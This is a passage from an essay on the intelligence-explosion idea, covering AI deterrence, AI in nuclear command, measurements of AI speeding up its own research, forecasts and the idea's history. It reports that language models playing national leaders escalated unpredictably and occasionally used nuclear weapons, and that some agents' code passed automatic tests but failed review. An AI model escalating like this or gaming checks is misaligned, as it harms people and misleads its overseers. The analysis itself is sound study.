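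MAIM's name imitates mutual assured destruction, but its penalty is much smaller. A government that attempts a nuclear first strike and fails may lose its cities, while one that attempts to build superintelligence and fails under MAIM loses a data centre. If it thinks it has a one in five chance of finishing before anyone stops it, it may decide to take the risk, and after a failure it can buy new chips and try again. The threat becomes frightening only if rivals are ready to go much further than sabotage, which between nuclear powers means risking nuclear war.

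The proposal has more in common with preventive attacks on nuclear programmes. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Iraq responded by secretly pursuing a larger programme. Around 2009 the computer program Stuxnet, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked perhaps a thousand Iranian centrifuges, but Iran replaced them. Neither Iraq nor Iran could strike back with nuclear weapons.

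*The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that MAIM does not lead to a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can do better by changing only its own behaviour. The post concludes that uncertainty about when to attack would encourage miscalculation. An AI project gets slightly better every week, without an event as clear as a missile launch, so one side may consider its work routine while the other believes this is its last chance to act.

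In a reply to their critics, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned its lead in AI into an advantage that nobody could overcome. They think the urge to sabotage will exist whether or not anyone recommends it, and that the sensible course is to make the situation more stable. China's first nuclear bomb is a partial counterexample. In 1963 and 1964 American officials discussed attacking China's nuclear facilities before it could test a bomb, and even raised the idea with Moscow, but they decided against it. China tested its first bomb in October 1964. But a few Chinese bombs did not threaten to end American power, so the precedent does not show that Washington would be equally patient about superintelligence.

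### AI in nuclear command

AI could also help cause a nuclear war without being superintelligent or having goals of its own. Armed forces want software that combines data from satellites and radars, picks out threats and suggests responses. According to the *Bulletin*'s 2026 statement, the head of US Strategic Command, which controls American nuclear forces, has promised that a human will always make the final decision. He also thought it conceivable that AI would be part of the systems advising that human.

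The promise may be worth less than it seems. Suppose a warning system never misses an attack but raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000, or about once every 27 years. If the chance of a real surprise attack is one in a thousand each year, about 97 per cent of the system's alarms will be false. A system with a tenth as many false alarms would bring this down to just under 80 per cent, but its false alarms would be about 270 years apart. The officers on duty would never have seen one and might have learned to trust the system completely. Petrov could compare his satellite warning with the ground radars. If a program had combined the two into a single high-confidence warning, he might have had less to check it against.

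Better software could also help prevent a war, for example by recognising sunlight on clouds or by giving leaders a few more minutes to decide. The case against letting it recommend action is stronger. In a 2024 study, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had language models play the leaders of eight imaginary countries. All five models tended to escalate conflicts in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons. No government is known to be planning to put a chatbot in charge of its missiles, so the study is more a warning about advice from such models than a forecast.

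In November 2024, at a meeting in Peru, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was the two countries' first joint statement on the matter. It is not a treaty, and it does not define control or cover warning systems. An inspector would also find it hard to tell how much an officer relies on what a screen shows.

In July 2026 Nobel laureates and other experts met near Rome and called for a stronger measure, a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command. *Humanity at the Threshold* (Global Nobel Laureates Assembly, 2026), their declaration, also asks nuclear states to give leaders more time to decide and to stop planning to launch on warning alone. Those two changes would reduce the danger from any faulty warning, whether from an AI or from a cheap chip like the one that failed in 1980.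 The declaration ends with the Russell–Einstein Manifesto's appeal to "remember your humanity, and forget the rest". *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (Clarke, 2026) quotes a researcher who thought the declaration's practical value would depend on whether governments turned it into rules. Governments would first have to agree on what counts as reckless integration.

### Arms control after New START

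People were proposing nuclear treaties as a model for AI just as those treaties were disappearing. New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two countries with no agreed limit on these weapons for the first time in decades. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported informal understanding to do nothing drastic for six months.

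When the six months ended, there was no new agreement. Moscow had offered to keep the main limits, but Washington wanted a better deal that included China, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that the Kremlin's spokesman made that complaint at the end of September. *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, describes a November meeting in Shenzhen where Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks and repeated that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". It reports no new limits from the meeting. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had used the same words in 1985, two years before they signed a treaty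 that abolished a whole class of missiles.

No treaty has ever limited the size of China's nuclear arsenal. An agreement to slow AI would therefore require the United States and China to accept a kind of mutual restraint they have never achieved with nuclear weapons, for a technology both consider vital to their economies. However, both would have a reason to agree if they believed that someone was about to build a machine that nobody would control.

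### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Some researchers think these warnings themselves do harm. When the Future of Life Institute asked for a pause in 2023, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues replied that the institute was dwelling on imaginary dangers. They pointed to harms companies were already causing, including exploiting workers, taking other people's data on a massive scale and concentrating power in a few hands. Other critics said that companies also advertise their products when they call them powerful enough to end the world.

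The usual reply is that people can worry about two things at once. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people and published the results in 2025. Participants saw headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about problems such as bias and misinformation. Whichever headlines they saw, participants were more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe.

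The result counts against the claim that talk of extinction makes the public forget everything else. It is less clear what it implies for politics, because legislatures have limited time and foundations have fixed budgets, while survey respondents reading headlines don't have to choose between causes. Whether the two causes compete also depends on the policy. Independent testing before release could catch both a biased model and one that deceives its makers, but a ban on superintelligence would not help someone wrongly rejected by a hiring program.

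## 2023 to 2026: is AI research speeding itself up?

The employees who petitioned in July 2026 for ways to slow AI thought their companies might soon automate AI research. That would test Good's central claim that there would be an intelligence explosion once machines could design better machines. Since 2023 researchers have tried to measure how much further progress each gain in research ability brings, and AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their research AI does.

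Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe a loop in which AI systems that do research enlarge a company's workforce, and the larger workforce builds better AI systems, which enlarge it again. AI can speed up research without starting an intelligence explosion, just as better computer chips have long helped engineers design chips without causing runaway progress. AI might be different because it could eventually do all of the research.

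### The threshold for acceleration

Whether the loop would speed up after full automation depends on the returns to research, which Chan and colleagues write as *r*. Roughly, *r* is the number of times software quality doubles when research effort doubles once. Suppose software twice as good lets a company run twice as many automated researchers on the same chips. If *r* is 1, twice as many researchers make the software twice as good, which doubles their number again, and progress keeps a steady pace. If *r* is 0.7, each round yields less than the one before and progress fades, while at 1.5 each round yields more and progress accelerates. An *r* above 1 corresponds to a *k* above 1 in the growth equation for Good's explosion.

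In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated *r* from the history of three fields of AI research. Their central estimates lay between 1.2 and 1.9, all above the threshold. But the 90 per cent ranges were 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so in two of the three fields the data also fit a loop that dies away.

Chan and colleagues calculated that, under the central estimates, each doubling of software quality would raise the pace of progress by an average of 31 per cent, so each doubling would take about 76 per cent as long as the one before. They assumed that the first would take 4.5 months, equivalent to a gain of about sixfold a year. That rate comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), in which Ho and colleagues estimated how quickly better methods reduce the computing power needed to train a system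 of a given ability. Nine doublings would take about 17 months, and progress would then be more than ten times as fast as today.

Small changes in the estimates make a large difference. If each doubling raised the pace by 7 per cent instead of 31, progress would take about five years to become ten times as fast. Software would also have to become billions of times better, compared with about 360 times in the central case, and physics may not allow that much improvement. The central case also makes progress infinite less than two months after it becomes ten times as fast. Solomonoff's equations had the same defect, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that such models break down at the extreme.

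The estimates of *r* may be too high because companies were buying far more computing power during the same years. Some methods help only in very large models, so gains attributed to better software may have depended on the extra chips. The estimates may also be too low, since most of them ignore improvements that companies make to a model after its main training. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting people who had published papers in each field, which could bias the result either way.

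Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought expected a milder explosion. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), they estimated about a 60 per cent chance that it would compress more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would compress more than ten.

### Chips, training runs and stubborn tasks

Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million automated researchers, if expert-level systems cost no more to run than today's. The leading companies employ thousands of people. But the estimate assumes that OpenAI would devote all its capacity for running models to this work, including what now serves its customers, and the automated researchers would also need chips for their experiments.

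A shortage of chips would matter less if careful thought could replace experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) shows that an explosion requires research labour and computing power to be good substitutes for each other. The limited data suggest that software alone could not produce an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient software would not remove this obstacle by itself, because it reduces the computing power needed for experiments and training runs by the same proportion. Nobody knows whether experiments have to grow this way. Researchers can already predict some features of large models from very small ones, but small experiments may miss methods that work only at large scale.

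Training a leading model can take three months or more. In the 17-month calculation, the third doubling takes less time than that, and the ninth takes about two weeks. To keep that pace, companies would have to improve existing models without training new ones from scratch. They do this to some extent now, but nobody knows how much improvement it could produce.

Tasks that are hard to automate also limit how much AI can speed up research. If AI did nine-tenths of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, research would go only ten times as fast. Progress could still keep accelerating if AI took over the remaining tasks quickly enough. There is little evidence about which tasks would take longest to automate.

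Chan and colleagues also expect a shortage of human-written training text, since the supply of internet text will probably grow too slowly after 2028 to support even today's pace. In mathematics and programming, models can learn from their own attempts, because a computer can check the answers. AI research shares some of this advantage, because an agent can change a training program and measure whether the result improves, while a biologist may have to wait months for an experiment.

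### What AI does inside the companies

AI wrote a few per cent of the code that Anthropic approved in January 2025 and over 80 per cent in May 2026, according to company figures that Chan and colleagues cite. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August.

Neither figure measures how much faster the research went. If coding takes up half of a researcher's week and AI makes it instant, the researcher can do at most twice as much research. When code is quick to write, people are also more likely to try ideas they once wouldn't have thought worth programming. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the AI-testing non-profit METR, argued in July 2026 that a large rise in Anthropic's code output implied a smaller rise in research. Some of his colleagues disagreed with his assumptions.

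Programmers can also misjudge how much AI helps them. In a controlled trial in early 2025 (METR 2025), 16 experienced developers worked on 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well. METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each task. They took 19 per cent longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster. METR also gave a few of the same tasks to an AI agent, whose code often passed the automatic tests but very rarely passed a human review.

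Those models are now long out of date. In a later round with newer ones, developers from the original trial took about 18 per cent less time with AI, although the margin of error included no effect. By then many developers did not want to work without AI and held back tasks they would have hated to do by hand, so the trial probably missed some of the largest gains. Instead of running trials, companies often ask their staff how much AI helps. In May, METR (2026) reviewed one such survey at Anthropic and found the results weak evidence, partly because of the small sample and the way Anthropic had framed the questions.

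### How long a task can an agent finish?

METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that an AI system completes half the time. The horizon of the best systems doubled about every seven months at first and has doubled every three or four months since 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, put the new pace at about tenfold a year but forecast that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, once training by trial and error took up a large part of companies' computing budgets. In November METR still found exponential growth in some abilities. If the faster trend continues, AI will complete projects that take a skilled person several months by mid-2028.

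A tenfold gain in the time horizon does not always mean the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. For the systems, tasks that take people half an hour were hardly more difficult than tasks that take two minutes. The step from three minutes to thirty was therefore much easier than the step from thirty minutes to five hours. Some of the past rise in the horizon may have occurred because systems were passing through this easier range.

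Agents do less well on the companies' everyday work. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), OpenAI reported in November that its agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded in 79 per cent of checks on training runs, but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks involving running trained models.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses a stricter standard, the length of task that agents complete four times out of five. Extending METR's measure to September's best models gives 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the figure from OpenAI's internal data and 177 times the figure from Google's, which would make the real horizons about twelve and nine minutes.

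The comparison is harsh because test designers choose tasks that people have completed and a computer can mark, while some tasks in real laboratories may be badly defined or impossible. How reliable an agent must be also depends on whether a person checks its work. An agent that succeeds half the time is useful if a person can quickly spot its failures. Unsupervised research needs more reliability, since an agent that gets each step right 80 per cent of the time will complete ten steps in a row only about once in nine attempts.

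### Ready-made problems and research judgement

Mathematics provides the best evidence that AI can do original research. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. *New Math from OpenAI*, by the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). That month Anthropic reported in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* that one of its models had found the core of a new algorithm with no human input. The algorithm refuted the exponential time hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long certain logic problems must take to solve. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), by the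 computer scientist Lance Fortnow, describes a computer-checked proof by OpenAI's AI that also refuted it. In November AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics.

But these problems were already defined, and a computer could check many of the proofs. The head of an AI laboratory has to decide which questions deserve weeks of computing time, and often doesn't find out for months whether the decision was right.

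Epoch AI, a research group, gave six recent models tasks from its own staff's work and graded the results by hand. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) reported that no model met the standard Epoch expects of employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent against that standard and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a serious weakness in any system that has to choose between possible improvements to itself.

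Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added longer and more open-ended tasks to METR's tests. In one task, models had to design new ways of evaluating AI. METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR tested public models, and the companies have stronger unreleased ones, which may do better.

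### A doubled pace at Anthropic

Between August and October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

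Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before on Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, with a 95 per cent range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When models from all developers were included, the figure fell to 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

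Outsiders cannot check this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other AI developers. Readers have to trust METR's judgement in combining evidence that was often open to several interpretations.

The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI doubles the pace of research. In August the company said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that its private estimate was just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the threshold, but agreed that their risk of causing a catastrophe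 was low. Anthropic wrote in its stock market listing documents that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a doubled pace implies a much larger boost to the researchers themselves:

- AI improves through better methods and through more computing power for training. If each used to contribute half of the progress and only methods have sped up, methods must now advance three times as fast to double the total. If methods used to contribute two-thirds, they must advance two and a half times as fast.
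- Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the supply of chips for experiments grows no faster than before, tripling the pace takes nine times as much labour. Allowing for uncertainty about AI's part in the speed-up, Cotra arrives at a range of four to nine times.
- Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour. Cotra's rough guess is about ten times as much.

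Anthropic's staff informally report a boost of about twelve times, which fits her estimate, but METR's own work gives reasons to distrust such reports.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that better algorithms have been the main source of recent growth in AI's abilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and outsiders have usually overestimated the figure. Kaplan's account makes a software-driven explosion more plausible and suggests that Cotra's estimate may be too high. If algorithms used to supply four-fifths of the progress, they need to advance only 2.25 times as fast to double the overall rate. That takes about five times as much labour, before allowing for new ideas becoming harder to find. But Kaplan still called computing power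 "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so a shortage of chips for experiments could still slow the feedback loop.

The doubled pace could also be a one-time increase. Hanson raised this possibility in his 1998 reply to Vinge, and it would fit if AI had taken over the easier parts of research but could not yet do the rest. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers reported "signs of life". Chan and colleagues think the gains from AI have not reached the level that would start an explosion but are probably getting close. If the pace keeps rising while the numbers of researchers and chips grow only as fast as before, the loop will be the most likely explanation.

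### Forecasts and their record

Those who expect an intelligence explosion within a few years think AI will automate AI research before most jobs, because the research takes place almost entirely on computers, often gives quick results, and is the work AI companies know best. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that AI could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027, and that vast numbers of copies might then make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, a superhuman AI programmer arrives in March 2027 and superintelligence follows by the end of that year.

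The scenario predicted the pace of research well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, judges that Anthropic's doubling came several months earlier than the scenario predicted. Its forecast of task length was poor. Naam finds that its figures are more than a hundred times too high for everyday work at OpenAI and Google.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has seen forecasts miss in both directions. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025), he noted that very fast progress could have produced agents with an eight-hour horizon by August 2025, but it had not. For 2026 he expected AI to speed up progress by only 15 to 30 per cent, well below METR's central estimate for Anthropic. Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, extrapolates Anthropic's internal figures to nearly full automation by the end of 2027. Cotra calculates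 that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

The heads of AI companies have usually described more gradual progress. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that people would get used to each advance before the next one arrived. He called researchers' use of AI "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" and expected systems that could work out new insights to arrive in 2026. Mathematical results from 2026 support that prediction.

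OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, announced that the company had met its goal of an automated "research intern", able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI itself judged that the goal had been met, and its figures from November suggest that the intern often fails at much shorter tasks. People still set the research priorities and decide which results to pursue. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but says this does not mean it should necessarily pursue rapid self-improvement.

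By then Amodei and Pachocki had called for a slowdown, which made the path sound less gentle, though their companies kept working on it. Smaller companies want to follow. Sakana AI, a Japanese company, opened a laboratory for recursive self-improvement in June and presented it as a way for Japan to compete without enormous data centres.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will bring change slowly. They compared it to electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. They expected AI to spread at a similar speed, limited by safety rules, habits and the time organisations need to change. They also warned that success on tests is weak evidence of usefulness in real jobs. This warning has held up well. Kapoor told MIT Technology Review in November that he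 was not surprised that models fell short on METR's open-ended tasks.

However, slow adoption elsewhere would not prevent an explosion inside a few AI companies, where adoption has been extremely fast. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is stronger against the claim that an explosion would transform everything else at once, since a new drug would still need clinical trials however quickly a machine designed it. Their forecast covers decades, so a few years of evidence cannot settle whether it is right. The fast forecasts can be tested sooner. If AI companies still need people to choose their experiments at the end of 2027, those forecasts will have been wrong about the date, though not necessarily about whether AI research can speed itself up.

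## Why the idea arose when it did: the competing explanations

Historians and critics have explained the fear of runaway machines by pointing to computers, the wartime laboratories, the end of the Cold War, religion, and wealthy enthusiasts for technology. Some of these writers want to know where the argument came from, and others want to know why so many people came to believe it. An explanation can answer one question well and the other badly. Four dates help to test them:

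- In 1932 a magazine story described machines that design better machines.
- In 1959 Good published the same idea as a forecast and mentioned the extermination of humanity.
- In 1983 Vinge called it a singularity.
- Between 2000 and 2014 supporters founded several of the best-known organisations that study the danger.

### Computers and science fiction

The simplest explanation is that once machines seemed able to learn, people began to argue that machines would design better ones. The timing mostly fits. Good gave his lecture at IBM in December 1958, five months after newspapers first reported on the perceptron. Bostrom published *Superintelligence* two years after neural networks began to beat other methods at recognising images, and the one-sentence statement on extinction came six months after the release of ChatGPT. But AI was making little visible progress when the Singularity Institute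 opened in 2000 and when Bostrom's paper on existential risks appeared in 2002.

The idea is older than electronic computers. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (Taylor and Dorin, 2018) traces self-reproducing and evolving machines through more than a century of fiction and speculation. In about 1867 Alfred Marshall, later a famous economist, described a robot to a Cambridge discussion club. Its brain was a set of wheels connected by bands. Whenever two wheels turned together, the band between them tightened, so the robot could learn associations. Marshall added that it might build others like itself, and natural selection would then favour the best. His paper was not published until 1994, so it probably had little influence.

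Stories in popular magazines later took the idea much further. In S. Fowler Wright's "Automata" (1929), machines design their own offspring. In John W. Campbell's "The Last Evolution" (1932), aliens invade Earth and the machines design a superintelligent machine to fight them. That machine starts a series of still better ones, and the last of them drives off the invaders, but no humans survive. Three years later, Campbell wrote about a thinking machine whose makers tell it to build better versions of itself.

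Campbell therefore described the loop more than 25 years before Good, without a computer to inspire him. He had no reason to think anyone could build such a machine, and he did not need one to write a story. Computers let Good present the idea as a forecast, because he could point to a device that already learned to recognise patterns.

Science fiction also reached the later writers directly. In his 1965 paper, Good discusses a story about a machine that refuses to design its successor. As a magazine editor, Campbell bought one of Vinge's first stories. According to Vinge, Campbell rejected another, about a human with amplified intelligence, because he thought nobody could write it.

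Taylor and Dorin searched mainly in English. Anyone who looks through a century of fiction for a modern idea will probably find something similar, but Campbell's stories are too close to Good's argument to dismiss as a chance resemblance. Neither computers nor fiction can explain why some experts were afraid and others were not. Hartree and Samuel knew the early machines as well as anyone but saw no threat in them.

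### Codebreakers and bomb-makers

In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan argues that the idea originated in the Cold War. He says the RAND Corporation, where Herman Kahn estimated how many people would survive hypothetical wars, taught people to think of intelligence as pure calculation, which let them measure it, rank it and imagine machines with more of it.

RAND did matter to American AI, since Allen Newell worked there when he helped write one of the first AI programs in the mid-1950s. But Turing proposed his test for machine intelligence at Manchester in 1950, and Good was already suggesting in 1951 that machines might surpass people. O'Sullivan also cites Ulam's 1958 recollection to credit von Neumann with predicting machines that would improve their own design, but Ulam's sentence does not mention intelligent machines.

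Turing and Good broke codes, von Neumann and Ulam worked on the bomb, and Wiener studied anti-aircraft guns. Their military work is weaker evidence than it looks for a link between the idea and the fear of nuclear war, because governments paid for many of the first computers in order to break codes or design weapons. The first large job for ENIAC, an early American computer, was a calculation for the hydrogen bomb. Anyone who understood computers in 1950 had therefore probably done military work. Hartree and Samuel had also done such work, but it did not make them fear machines.

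The metaphors, such as Good's "explosion" and Turing's atomic pile, came from the bomb. But Campbell published "The Last Evolution" the year before Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction, so a writer could describe machines designing better machines without that comparison. Nuclear physics added the idea of a critical threshold.

Methods and moral arguments carried over later. In *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, Beard and Torres (2024) argue that the first scholars of existential risk largely borrowed their methods from scientists who had warned about nuclear war and pollution. Those scientists traced a chain from one cause to a catastrophe, such as from bombs to fires to soot to famine, and looked for a link to break. Bostrom's argument about superintelligence has the same form. Beard and Torres think the method works badly when many causes interact.

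They also cite Carl Sagan's estimate that 500 trillion people might yet live if humanity lasted another ten million years. Sagan made the estimate in a 1983 article about nuclear winter to show how much would be lost if humanity went extinct. Twenty years later, Bostrom estimated that computers built throughout our local supercluster of galaxies could support about 10^38 simulated lives every century. His number was vastly larger mainly because he counted simulated people, but his moral reasoning was much the same.

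### Moynihan and Torres on extinction

Good's remark about extermination also depended on the idea that humanity could disappear permanently. Thomas Moynihan and Émile Torres have each written a book on the history of that idea, and they disagree about when people acquired it.

Moynihan gives most of the credit to the Enlightenment. Hear This Idea's *Thomas Moynihan on the History of Existential Risk* summarises his case. Fossils showed that species die out, and the new mathematics of probability let people reason about events that had never happened. Philosophers also stopped assuming that the universe protects whatever is valuable. Moynihan presents this as a clear example of intellectual progress.

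Torres's *Human Extinction* (2024) divides the history into "existential moods". In Salon's *We're all gonna die!*, Torres dates the first great change to the 1850s, when educated people were losing their religious faith and physicists had found a law implying that the Sun would burn out. Fear that humanity might soon destroy itself came a century later, after the Castle Bravo test of 1954 spread fallout around the world. Between 1980 and 1990, scientists learned that an asteroid had probably killed the dinosaurs, which meant that nature could also destroy humanity. The latest mood is the belief that the worst is still to come. Torres describes these changes as a series of traumas.

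Moynihan and Torres disagree partly about what to count. Moynihan looks for the first people to state the idea, while Torres asks when a large number of educated people accepted that a particular danger could kill everyone. Baron d'Holbach's remarks in the 1770s are therefore much more important to Moynihan's account than to Torres's.

Torres exaggerates in claiming that almost nobody worried about self-inflicted extinction before Castle Bravo. In 1950, Szilard had described on American radio a bomb that could kill everyone. But fear became much more common after the test, and Good mentioned extermination less than five years later. That fits Torres's chronology, though there is no evidence that Good had fallout in mind. The idea of machines exterminating humanity was also older than nuclear weapons, since robots wipe out humanity in Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*

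Moynihan and Torres also use history for different purposes. Moynihan objects to what he calls "suspicious" history, which uses an idea's past to discredit it. Harper (2021), in *Elites Against Extinction*, replies that Moynihan's book *X-Risk* leaves out the embarrassing parts, since it never uses the word "eugenics" although many of the British writers it discusses wanted to control human breeding. Moynihan worked with Bostrom's institute, and Torres is one of its fiercest critics, so neither is neutral. A story of progress can mislead as easily as a suspicious one. People were right that humanity could die out, but this does not show that AI will cause it.

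### Did the end of the Cold War leave a gap?

If people need something to fear, the fear of machines might have replaced the fear of nuclear war when the Cold War ended. Harper dates the turning point to 1999, when Bostrom published an article defending the doomsday argument. Harper reads its title as a sign that post-Cold War optimism had ended.

The dates rule out this explanation of the idea. Good gave his first talks on the ultraintelligent machine in October 1962, the month of the Cuban missile crisis. Vinge wrote about the singularity in January 1983, eight months before Petrov's false alarm. Drexler's and Moravec's books were also in print before the Berlin Wall opened in 1989. Torres suggests in Salon that fears accumulated during the Cold War, as "ultra-intelligent" machines joined nuclear weapons, pesticides and overpopulation.

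Asteroids are a better example of a danger that filled the gap. In the early 1990s geologists confirmed that a huge crater in Mexico dated from the time the dinosaurs died, and in 1998 Hollywood released two films about an object on course to hit the Earth. The weapons laboratories were looking for new work in those years, and Edward Teller and Lowell Wood, who had both studied whether bombs could ignite the air, spent part of the decade promoting nuclear explosives as a defence against asteroids.

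The Cold War's end explains the organisations somewhat better. In 1970 Good proposed an association to study the dangers of intelligent machines, but the Singularity Institute did not open until thirty years later, and the institutes at Oxford and Cambridge came later still. Less anxiety about nuclear war may have freed donors and researchers for other subjects. But people could organise around a new technology during the Cold War, as Drexler did when he founded the Foresight Institute in 1986. The growth of the internet and the fortunes people made from it fit the later dates more closely.

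### The religious explanation

In *Apocalyptic AI* (2008), Geraci finds three features of early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing in popular books about robots and AI: alienation from the present world, hope for a heavenly new one, and the expectation that people will enter it in purified bodies. Kurzweil and Moravec fit this description well, because both looked forward to people moving their minds into machines. In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Geraci attributes such beliefs to the pervasive influence of Judaeo-Christian ideas about the end of the world.

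Those ideas are about two thousand years old, so they cannot explain why Good made his forecast in 1959 rather than a century earlier. They could explain why so many readers found the singularity familiar. They also explain the hope better than the fear. In a religious apocalypse, God judges the world and the faithful live on. When Bostrom's badly programmed machine turns the solar system into a calculator, nobody is judged or saved. Hear This Idea quotes Moynihan on this contrast: "apocalypse secures a sense of an ending, extinction anticipates the ending of sense."

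If hope of salvation shaped the forecasts, people should tend to predict that human-level AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested this in 2012 on 95 dated predictions and found no such tendency. More than a third of the predictions, however, put human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. O'Sullivan also criticizes this kind of moving horizon, arguing that it is near enough to attract investment and far enough away to avoid accountability. The pattern is a reason to distrust the dates, but it is not evidence that religious hope shaped them.

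A resemblance to religion would not refute the argument in any case. In 1931 Georges Lemaître, a physicist and Catholic priest, proposed that the universe had begun as a "primeval atom". Some physicists disliked the theory partly because it sounded like the biblical creation. In 1965 astronomers reported radiation left over from the early universe, and most physicists came to accept that the universe began hot and dense. No comparable evidence exists yet for the singularity. Its resemblance to religion is a good reason to look for wishful thinking, but a critic still has to show which premise is wrong.

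In *Engineering Prophecies*, Geraci also makes an objection that doesn't depend on any resemblance between Kurzweil's books and the Book of Revelation. He argues that a machine that answers someone's email may only show that people have come to expect less from email, and he thinks the leap from such tasks to godlike machines is greater than enthusiasts admit.

### Transhumanists and their donors

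Bell and Taillandier's *Cosmos-Politanism* begins the story of transhumanism after the First World War, with the British scientists J. B. S. Haldane and J. D. Bernal. Both were socialists who hoped that science would redesign humanity and abolish war and hunger. Over the following decades the movement's centre shifted from Britain to the United States and from socialism to various kinds of liberalism, and its supporters came to favour computing as well as biology. In 1988 two students in California started the magazine *Extropy*, whose readers later argued about AI and nanotechnology by email. In 1998 Bostrom helped to found the World Transhumanist Association.

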